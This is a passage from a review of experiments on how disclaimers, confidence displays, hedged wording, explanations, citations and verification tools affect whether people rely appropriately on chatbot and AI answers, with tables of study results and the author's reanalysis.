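The reviewers' judgment of general warnings is reasonable, but it rests on few experiments. Their table of 18 studies includes the trial on medical students, the first Toronto comparison and the experiments on the economics article. It leaves out *Fakes of Varying Shades* and the classroom experiment, which were both more favorable to disclaimers. The reviewers classify all 18 studies as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism, so it is usually unclear at which step a disclaimer failed.

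The experiments on general disclaimers were also too short to show much habituation. Participants typically finished the first Toronto comparison in under 10 minutes and *Fakes of Varying Shades* in about 16. Bo and colleagues suggest that disclaimers may work best for new users or for tools people use only occasionally.

The main evidence for targeted information comes from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). The researchers asked 225 people to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Each person judged 30 items. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI they were told was 90% accurate. A third group had the same AI and was told the same figure, but also saw a note on ten items from two categories in which the AI performed much worse. The note gave the AI's accuracy on that type of item.

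Both groups with an AI therefore had general information about its reliability. The third group also had information about where the errors were likely to be. These descriptions could raise accuracy in two ways. People were better able to correct the AI's mistakes on items with a note, and they relied on the AI more on items without one, where it was more accurate.

The second effect resembles the implied truth effect, in which people place more confidence in unmarked items. It helped here because the notes covered the AI's known weak spots. If developers had missed a third weak category, this extra confidence could have led people to accept more errors in it. The study tested image and review classifiers, so it does not show whether chatbot users would react the same way.

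The descriptions had no significant effect on how much participants said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, though they became more selective about when to follow it.

Blanchard and colleagues summarize these results as an improvement across three domains, but Cabrera and colleagues more cautiously report that the benefit depended on how obvious the AI's failures already were and whether people could find the right answer once they knew the AI might be wrong. For example, a note that an AI often confuses two kinds of bird does little to help someone who can't tell them apart. Each group also had only 25 people per task.

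Cabrera and colleagues explain why developers might describe an AI's known failures instead of fixing them. Fixing a failure is often slow and expensive because it can require a lot of new training data, and it can cause other failures. Developers can also know that an AI often gets a certain type of item wrong without knowing which answers are wrong. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping the descriptions short, limiting them to common or serious failures so that people do not start to ignore them, and making clear what the user should do.

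A more specific chatbot disclaimer might replace "Check important info" with a warning that the model often invents page numbers or misstates drug doses. None of the 18 studies in the review compared different categories of content within one experiment, so it is unclear whether people would check citations or doses more carefully if they knew that chatbots often get them wrong.

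## Experiments on confidence and uncertainty displays

A confidence display can mark one answer, or even one word, as doubtful, whereas a note that an AI often confuses two kinds of bird applies to every answer about those birds.

### What a confidence figure must do

A confidence figure is useful only if it matches how often the AI is right (calibration), is higher for right answers than for wrong ones (discrimination), and is read by users as intended. Calibrated trust is a separate term that describes the user's attitude.

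Suppose a chatbot shows "80% confident" on every answer and is right 80% of the time. Its figures are perfectly calibrated, but like a general disclaimer, they don't help the user tell which 20 of every 100 answers are wrong. If she has time to check 20 answers, she will find about four of the errors. Now suppose the chatbot shows 95% on 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% on the other 20, of which four are right. It is still right 80% of the time and perfectly calibrated, but she can find 16 of the 20 errors by checking the 20 low-confidence answers.

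A confidence figure can also separate right answers from wrong ones well even if it is badly calibrated. If the chatbot showed 99% and 90% instead of 95% and 20%, the figures would still sort its answers the same way. A user who took them at face value would accept nearly everything, but one who had learned that 90% meant an answer was probably wrong could use them as well as the original figures.

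*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same distinction and argues that language models are much better at calibration than at discrimination. A common measure of discrimination, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the studies the paper reviews, scores on realistic factual questions clustered between 0.70 and 0.85. The chatbot that showed 95% and 20% would score about 0.88, slightly better than most real ones.

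They also simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers too. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of them. A user who ignores every answer below some level of confidence also loses right answers. She can keep them by checking the doubtful answers instead, but that takes time.

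Yona and colleagues therefore want models to hedge doubtful answers rather than withhold them. Each hedge should reflect the model's internal state, so that "I am uncertain" means the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. This should be achievable, because it doesn't require determining whether the answer is true. But it can't catch wrong answers that a model gives consistently. Those errors would carry no hedge, so the implied truth effect could make users especially likely to accept them.

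AI confidence figures are often unreliable. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes research in which four language models tended to overestimate how well they would do at tasks such as trivia questions and predicting football results. Users also interpret the same figure differently. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some interviewees took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while one thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues) points out that studies also label figures differently, with some treating 75% as high confidence and others as medium.

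### Hedged wording

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can often see the probability it assigned to each option, but users normally see only the written answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information is lost as a result. They call the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's confidence the calibration gap. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

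In one study, 301 participants in the United States read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Many of the questions were too hard for most participants to answer alone, so they had to judge largely by the explanation. The 122 who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy.

The other 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The wording was "I am not sure the answer is A", "I am somewhat sure the answer is A" or "I am sure the answer is A" (UC Irvine, 2025). People were more confident in the answer when the explanation sounded surer. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, people became less overconfident and better at picking out wrong answers. Longer explanations also made people more confident, even when the extra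 length did not make the answers more accurate.

This is good evidence that ordinary chatbot prose leaves out useful information. The size of the benefit in everyday use is less certain, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to span the range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A chatbot with high confidence on nearly every question, and usually correct answers, would use the doubtful wording less often. Hedges are also only as informative as the model's confidence, so users who can't judge an answer themselves are limited by how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

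Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, studied how people act on hedged AI answers. They gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers were based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of them were wrong. The first group saw no hedges. In the second, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI, and all four groups could search the web.

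People who saw the AI's answers without hedges agreed with it 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, with agreement at 77.6% and accuracy at 67.9%, and these could be due to chance. The group without AI had the highest accuracy, at 74.2%.

The evidence that chatbots should always hedge in the first person is weaker than it looks. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the group that saw first-person hedges and the group that saw impersonal ones. Compared with unhedged answers in the same group, impersonal hedges reduced agreement more (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than first-person hedges did (from 79.5% to 73.4%). The wording may still affect what people blame for the uncertainty, since those who saw first-person hedges were more likely to attribute it to the AI's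 limitations (20.7% versus 7.4%). They were also less willing to use the system than either of the other groups that saw its answers.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a hedge that carries no information. The sensitivity and bias figures below come from applying the signal detection formulas to the published rates.

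| | Right when AI was right | Right when AI was wrong | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | – | – |
| AI, no hedges in any answer | 88.5% | 33.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
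| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

In the first-person group, a hedge made people less ready to accept an answer but hardly changed their sensitivity, meaning how well they told right answers from wrong ones. In the impersonal group, a hedge lowered sensitivity. Both groups still had higher sensitivity than people who never saw hedges, even on answers without a hedge. Seeing occasional hedges may have made people more careful throughout, although this comparison is exploratory and rests on only eight questions.

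The gain in accuracy also depended on the AI being wrong half the time. If people responded in the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, adding a first-person hedge to a random answer would lower their accuracy on that answer from about 87% to 85%, and adding an impersonal hedge would lower it from about 89% to 80%. Even if the AI used first-person hedges on all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, overall accuracy would rise only from about 87% to 88%, because people still followed nearly half of the wrong answers that had a hedge. They might take hedges more seriously once they learned that a hedge always meant an error.

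Hedges led people to check more, but still far less than people without AI did. People in the first-person group reported using their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. In the group without AI, 92.9% of answers relied on such a search, which probably helps explain why that group did best.

### Labels and percentages

Designers can also show the AI's confidence outside the answer, as a label or number. Warren and colleagues tested several versions of this in by far the largest experiment in this section, with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person spent at least 30 seconds looking at a screenshot of one short chatbot conversation.

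The conversation was about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or dosing labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some people saw a correct answer, while others saw advice to water the plant every day, a calculation that multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

The experiment tested five kinds of indicator against a comparison group that saw none. Three showed only confidence: a label reading high or low, the same information in a more prominent bubble, and a percentage (85% or 30%). A fourth showed source icons. The fifth combined source icons with a sentence suggesting high or low confidence, such as a remark that not many sources listed the same instructions.

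On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 and incorrect ones at 3.63, so they could barely tell them apart. Among those who saw an arbitrary confidence indicator, high confidence raised the average rating from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as being correct did.

Warren and colleagues found no clear sign that displaying high confidence affected ratings of right and wrong answers differently. If the effects of correctness and displayed confidence add up, an always-accurate indicator would double the difference between ratings of right and wrong answers, to about 0.3 points, and an always-wrong one would nearly eliminate it. Because 0.3 points is about a third of the typical spread between people's ratings, even an always-accurate indicator of this kind would leave many people rating wrong answers highly.

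The choice of indicator accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in trust. People trusted chatbots with plain confidence labels or source icons slightly more than those with percentages, but that doesn't mean the labels helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct and asked about trust again. The choice of indicator no longer had a clear effect, while correctness accounted for nearly half of the variation in trust. This is unsurprising, since a guess about whether an answer is right is little use once people know. But it means the indicators left no obvious lasting impression of the chatbot as honest or trustworthy.

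Trust fell further after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues think people judge confident errors especially harshly, and they suggest that cautious indicators may therefore be preferable. But trust may have fallen further partly because the high-confidence indicator had raised it beforehand. A cautious indicator could also lead people to reject correct answers, which this experiment could not measure.

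People trusted the medical answers less than the others, whatever the indicator. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators also had weaker effects for medical questions, although they found no clear difference between topics when they analyzed perceived accuracy.

The experiment measured only what people thought of a mock conversation. Participants didn't have to water a plant, choose a dose or decide whether to look something up, and they saw the chatbot answer only one question. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that people may have paid little attention to the indicators because nothing depended on them.

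### When the display is wrong

Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice with its stated confidence (high, moderate or slight), and could change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people working alone were right on about 26%.

The AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Accuracy rose by only two points on the seven puzzles where it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The AI had medium confidence on the remaining five.

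Fregosi and colleagues call the eight puzzles calibrated and the seven miscalibrated, but the experiment varied discrimination, comparing labels that point to the right choice with labels that point to the wrong one. A calibrated AI can sometimes be highly confident and wrong, as long as this happens as often as its confidence figures imply.

Confidence labels had their strongest effect on people who started with a wrong answer and then saw correct advice. When the AI was highly confident, they accepted its advice more often than they rejected it. When it was only slightly confident, they rejected it far more often. People can therefore lose much of the AI's benefit when it shows low confidence in a right answer. Highly confident wrong advice also led more people to abandon a right answer, although most kept it.

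Across the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, the label matched the correctness of the advice eight times and failed to match it seven times, so overall it was almost useless, but participants still followed it. They rated highly confident advice as more useful than slightly confident advice (2.48 versus 1.87 out of 4). Whether confidence matched correctness made much less difference to their ratings (2.21 versus 2.09). A company that chose its confidence display by asking users which answers they found helpful could easily end up with one that was too confident.

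The difference between 20 points and two may not be entirely due to the labels. The two sets contained different puzzles, always in the same order, so one set may have been harder or easier to improve on. No group saw the advice without a label, so it is impossible to say whether the good labels helped or the bad ones did harm.

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) varied the AI's calibration. In the first experiment, 126 people identified photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. After ten practice photographs, each person judged 30 more.

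In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers added information during the practice. They told participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, whether each of the participants' answers was right, and how accurate the AI had been overall. The table uses the paper's own rates of "misuse" (reliance on wrong advice) and "disuse" (rejection of right advice).

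| | Average confidence 60% | Average confidence 70% | Average confidence 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without extra information** | | | |
| Misuse | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Disuse | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| **With extra information** | | | |
| Misuse | 32.1% | 29.1% | 31.6% |
| Disuse | 80.3% | 72.7% | 80.4% |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

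When the AI's average confidence shifted by only ten points, people missed out on about five points of the accuracy they could have gained. Overconfidence led to more misuse and underconfidence to more disuse. Only 26.2% of people with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident, and only 28.6% of those with the underconfident AI recognized that it was underconfident.

With the extra information, about three-quarters recognized it, but they did little better on the task. For the overconfident AI, misuse fell by almost ten points and disuse rose by about seven. People learned that the confidence figures were too high, but they also trusted the AI's answers less, even though its accuracy had not changed.

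The message itself may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claimed 90% confidence but was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one, so anyone who took it literally would have overcorrected. A more precise message, such as "subtract ten points from each figure", might work better, but Li and colleagues did not test one. They conclude that the best remedy is to fix the AI's figures. Their results support this, since people in both experiments gained most from the AI whose average confidence matched its accuracy.

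### One score or many

A single score can be misleading for a long answer, in which nine statements may be solid and the tenth invented. Marking the doubtful part would seem more useful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this on 192 people with difficult yes-or-no medical questions, following the design used by Kim and colleagues. Everyone saw the same eight answers, half of them wrong, with links and a search tool for checking. Participants had one of four displays:

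- No information about uncertainty.
- A bar showing one uncertainty percentage for the whole answer.
- A diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- Red shading on words to which the model had given a low probability, with darker shades for lower probabilities.

The sensitivity and bias figures again come from the published rates.

| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
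|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Response bias | −0.49 | −0.43 | −0.48 | −0.69 |
| Final accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

None of the displays clearly improved accuracy. Word shading made people more likely to agree with the AI, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. One possible reason is the implied truth effect, since people may have taken the unshaded words as verified. The experiment can't confirm this because it included no question about how much people trusted particular words. In the Toronto comparison, by contrast, people with highlighting followed less advice on the logic questions, both good and bad.

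Shading words by their probability may be a poor guide to errors, because a model can give a word a low probability when several words would do equally well. If "physician" and "doctor" are about equally likely, the chosen word may turn red even though the statement is true. Some participants found that the shading helped them decide what to check, and others called it "visual noise".

The diagram of reasoning steps reduced checking. People opened the links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no display, and searched the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. They agreed with the AI about as often as they did without the display, but were less sure of their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. If so, a display meant to encourage doubt may have led people to stop checking too soon, because its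 percentages came from the same model as the answer.

These results don't show that marking single claims is a bad idea, because the displays differed in more than the amount of detail. The model generated its own uncertainty estimates for whole answers and reasoning steps, while the shading came from word probabilities, and only the diagram set out arguments for and against the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues also left the model's overconfidence uncorrected to test the kind of signals that current systems might show. A fairer test would mark individual factual claims using a signal known to separate true claims from false ones, and compare that display with a single score based on the same signal.

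Even with better signals, users would still have to find the right answer. Many participants who checked the medical answers failed to identify the errors. One reported carefully checking information through web searches and feeling very confident in the results, but got only half of the yes-or-no questions right.

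## Experiments on explanations, sources and forced pauses

Confidence displays show users how likely an error is, but designers can also change how much extra time or effort it takes to check an answer. A link that opens at the right paragraph can replace a three-minute search with a 20-second look. A forced pause doesn't make checking quicker, but users who have to wait ten seconds anyway lose no time by rereading the answer. Explanations can make checking easier, as in the maze experiments, or lead users to think it is unnecessary.

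### Explanations and sources in one experiment

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. Participants saw its answer alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The researchers asked participants not to search the web.

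The sensitivity and bias figures are again calculated from the published rates, and the times are averages over right and wrong answers.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when AI was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Response bias | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |
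| Wanted to ask a follow-up question when AI was wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |
| Seconds per question | 58 | 64 | 79 | 82 |

Sensitivity starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers seemed more plausible than its right ones.

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. They also made answers feel complete. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of people wanted to ask it something else, but only 28% did when the wrong answer came with one.

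Showing sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, as a safeguard should, but added about 21 seconds per question. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid much of the sources' benefit on those answers.

Accuracy was still low in every condition. Averaged over cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, it was 44.5% with bare answers, 47.7% with explanations, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both. The ranking would change with a better AI. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 63% of the questions right with bare answers, 69% with sources, 72% with explanations and 74% with both. Explanations would then raise accuracy mainly by making people more likely to accept the AI's answers, which would usually be right, but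 people who saw them would still miss 83% of the questions the AI got wrong.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got only 37.0% of the questions right, but that was higher than the 24.2% for those who had sources and didn't open them and the 19.5% for those who had none. Opening a source was associated with spending about a minute longer on the question. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

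Readers could have caught some errors without checking a source, because three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so in this study a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those that had a consistent one. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect which questions had them. Kim and colleagues suggest that interfaces highlight contradictions, which would mean readers don't have to find them on their own.

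The researchers had earlier watched 16 people use ChatGPT freely. In 11 cases, participants reached the right answer after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these they had checked a source. One participant asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant accepted its answer at first but found the mistake by reading the sources. In four of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

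### Explanations for wrong diagnoses

Explanations can mislead more easily on medical questions, because readers often can't test them. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to three groups of 37. The students had finished their basic courses but not begun their main hospital training. They answered 25 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. One group saw no explanations, one saw correct AI explanations, and one saw misleading AI explanations that often drew a false conclusion from true premises.

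Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, gives the main results:

| | No explanation | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (out of 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Errors that matched the wrong option promoted in the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |

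Correct and misleading explanations raised students' confidence by about the same amount. Students with correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those with misleading explanations were about equally confident either way.

Teng and colleagues conclude that for beginners, the harm from plausible misinformation outweighs the benefit of correct explanations. The gap is oddly large, though. By the figures above, misleading explanations raised the share of all answers that matched the promoted wrong option from about 20% to 64%, whereas correct explanations raised the share of right answers by only two percentage points. If students follow whatever they read, correct explanations should have helped them a lot. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed to an option more plainly, even though the researchers kept length and format similar. The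 questions were also very hard for these students, since 21% accuracy is close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The study is therefore good evidence that misleading explanations can steer beginners, but weak evidence that correct explanations can't help them.

In a larger experiment led by Orson Xu of Columbia University, nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions from images with help from an AI. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation, which could be similar images, a heat map or a paragraph written by a language model. According to Columbia DBMI, the university's biomedical informatics department, written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If these are percentage-point changes compared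 with working alone, this help improves accuracy on average when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. The AI in the experiment was accurate enough to improve lay people's diagnoses overall.

But they gained mostly by deferring to it. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports that lay people trusted written explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague or generic ones more convincing. Vague explanations may appeal to people partly because they contain little that anyone could test.

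Physicians were good at resisting wrong advice. An experienced doctor can compare an explanation with her own diagnosis, so checking takes little effort, while a lay person may have nothing to compare it with. However, the written explanations added little for physicians, which suggests that explanations can be least useful to the people best able to check them. DHInsights reports that physicians' accuracy improved by 17.7% with written explanations and 25.8% with the bare prediction, a difference that could be due to chance.

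### Reasoning traces and two-sided arguments

Many chatbots now show some of the text that a model generates before its final answer, or a summary of that text. This text is often called a reasoning trace. It resembles the working that a teacher checks in a math exam, but it is not always a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, and few users can follow a long trace in an unfamiliar subject.

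*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested traces on high school graduates. Participants judged whether an AI had correctly solved each of eight math, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, and it had solved four. The researchers chose people who knew enough to read the explanations but usually not enough to solve the problems, and paid them 25 cents for each correct judgment. The five groups had 25 people each. The sensitivity and bias figures again come from the published rates.

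| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, while traces and one-sided arguments persuaded people whether the answer was right or wrong. People who saw the full trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no explanation, and accepted many more right ones. Their accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with two-sided arguments and higher than the 53.8% with no explanation. "False trust", which the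 paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% in the other groups.

Two-sided arguments were the only version with which people accepted noticeably fewer wrong answers without also accepting fewer right ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54% to 47% could easily be chance. Villavicencio and colleagues tested a diagram of arguments for and against, which did not improve accuracy either and reduced checking.

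Participants' helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation helped them judge answers correctly. They rated one-sided arguments helpful 83.0% of the time and traces only 56.5%. They accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they found helpful, and judged 55.8% of those answers correctly. They accepted only 35.6% of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful, but judged 66.7% of them correctly. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so confusion was a useful warning. A company that rewrote traces to be clearer and more satisfying might remove that warning.

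### Citations that nobody opens

People who don't open a citation see only a sign that evidence exists. Two experiments tested what happens when that evidence doesn't exist.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed search results to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. The questions ranged from gun control to how often adults need vaccines, and the answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries at the top of its search results. Some participants saw no references, while others saw references that were sometimes accurate and sometimes invented, broken or otherwise invalid.

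References raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid references did so as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people with less education. Li and Aral measured ratings rather than decisions, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have acted on a bad answer. They also found that people who trusted the AI more spent less time evaluating its results. If trust is the cause, a false reference could make people less likely to check the answer and discover that the reference is false.

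Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Participants saw its answers with zero, one or five citations and rated how much they trusted each answer. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with links taken at random from other people's questions, so the links could be unrelated to the question asked.

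Citations raised trust even when they were random, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one. In this experiment, people could notice a mismatch without opening the page, since hovering over a citation displayed its web address. They hovered over citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%. The check takes only a second or two, so effort alone can't explain why people skipped it.

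People who looked at a citation trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues interpret looking as a sign of distrust, on the theory that people monitor those they don't trust. Some people may also have lost trust after seeing an irrelevant address, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

Good citations also raised confidence in Kim and colleagues' study. When wrong answers came without an explanation, citations raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. In this study, though, some participants read the links and found evidence against the AI's answer. A product with bad citations would still raise users' confidence but give them much less protection against wrong answers.

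### Verification buttons and claim-by-claim evidence

If people ignore links, designers can make the check more prominent or require it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar randomly assigned 477 people to chat with different versions of a supposed new AI health assistant that gave false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant was either more or less conversational. It also had either no checking feature, an icon warning that the information might be incorrect, a button people could press to check the answer against evidence, or a similar button they had to press before continuing.

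People found the false claims more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human judgment and feeling. There had been little direct evidence that a human-like manner can increase trust in wrong answers, and this experiment supports the idea.

The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and that nearly half of participants checked when they could. Far fewer looked at citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. However, participants asked only one question and knew they were helping to test a new product. If people had to press a button before every answer, they might soon do it out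 of habit.

Every answer in this experiment was wrong, so the results can't show whether the buttons help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who pressed the optional button may already have been suspicious.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) similarly found that a warmer chatbot led people to agree with more of its wrong answers. People kept relying on the chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools. Some always checked and others never did, much like the people in Kim and colleagues' experiment who opened every source or none. If checking depends mostly on the person, a better tool may mainly save time for people who would have checked anyway.

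If a long AI answer only links to a 15-page paper, the reader still has to do most of the checking. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that does more of this checking. It splits both the answer and the source papers into single claims, then matches them. Users can click a claim in the answer to see the matching claim and evidence from a paper. They can also see which claims in the answer have no match, and which relevant claims in the papers the answer left out.

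The researchers tested PaperTrail on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, most of whom used language models at least weekly. Each person edited two AI-written texts about missions to Mars, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that showed the source passage behind a sentence. The researchers suggested spending about 20 minutes on each text.

| | Ordinary sources | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
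| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the AI's text kept (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the result (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability were significantly lower with PaperTrail than with ordinary sources, but people kept about as much of the AI's text. Those who trusted the AI more changed less of its text when they had ordinary sources (a correlation of 0.57), but not when they used PaperTrail (0.06).

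Participants seem to have been skeptical without changing how much they relied on the AI, and their comments suggest why. More than half mentioned lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Others complained of slow responses and a cluttered screen. PaperTrail made doubtful claims easier to find, but people still had to decide what the text should say and rewrite it.

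The amount of editing is a crude measure, though, because rewriting a sound paragraph for style changes the score much more than correcting one false number. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not measure whether the final texts contained fewer errors, so PaperTrail may have helped people make better edits without making more of them. The experiment also cannot show whether the drop in trust was justified.

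### Pauses and cognitive forcing

Another approach is to make quick acceptance harder. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied this idea to AI advice in a 2021 paper, *To Trust or to Think*, which reported that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance. These features interrupt a quick decision so that people have to think, for example by making them wait. Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's has a similar purpose, and Xu and colleagues recommend it for medical AI.

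A forced pause gives users no new information so, like a disclaimer, it should help most when they can find the error in what is already on the screen. A ten-second pause is little use to someone who would need three minutes and another website to check the answer. A pause also delays people who were about to accept a right answer, and could lead some of them to reject it.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to limit these drawbacks by forcing a pause only when a user's trust was high. Participants answered each of 30 problems twice, before and after seeing a simulated AI's answer and confidence. After each problem, they learned whether they and the AI were right, then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Lay people answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms.

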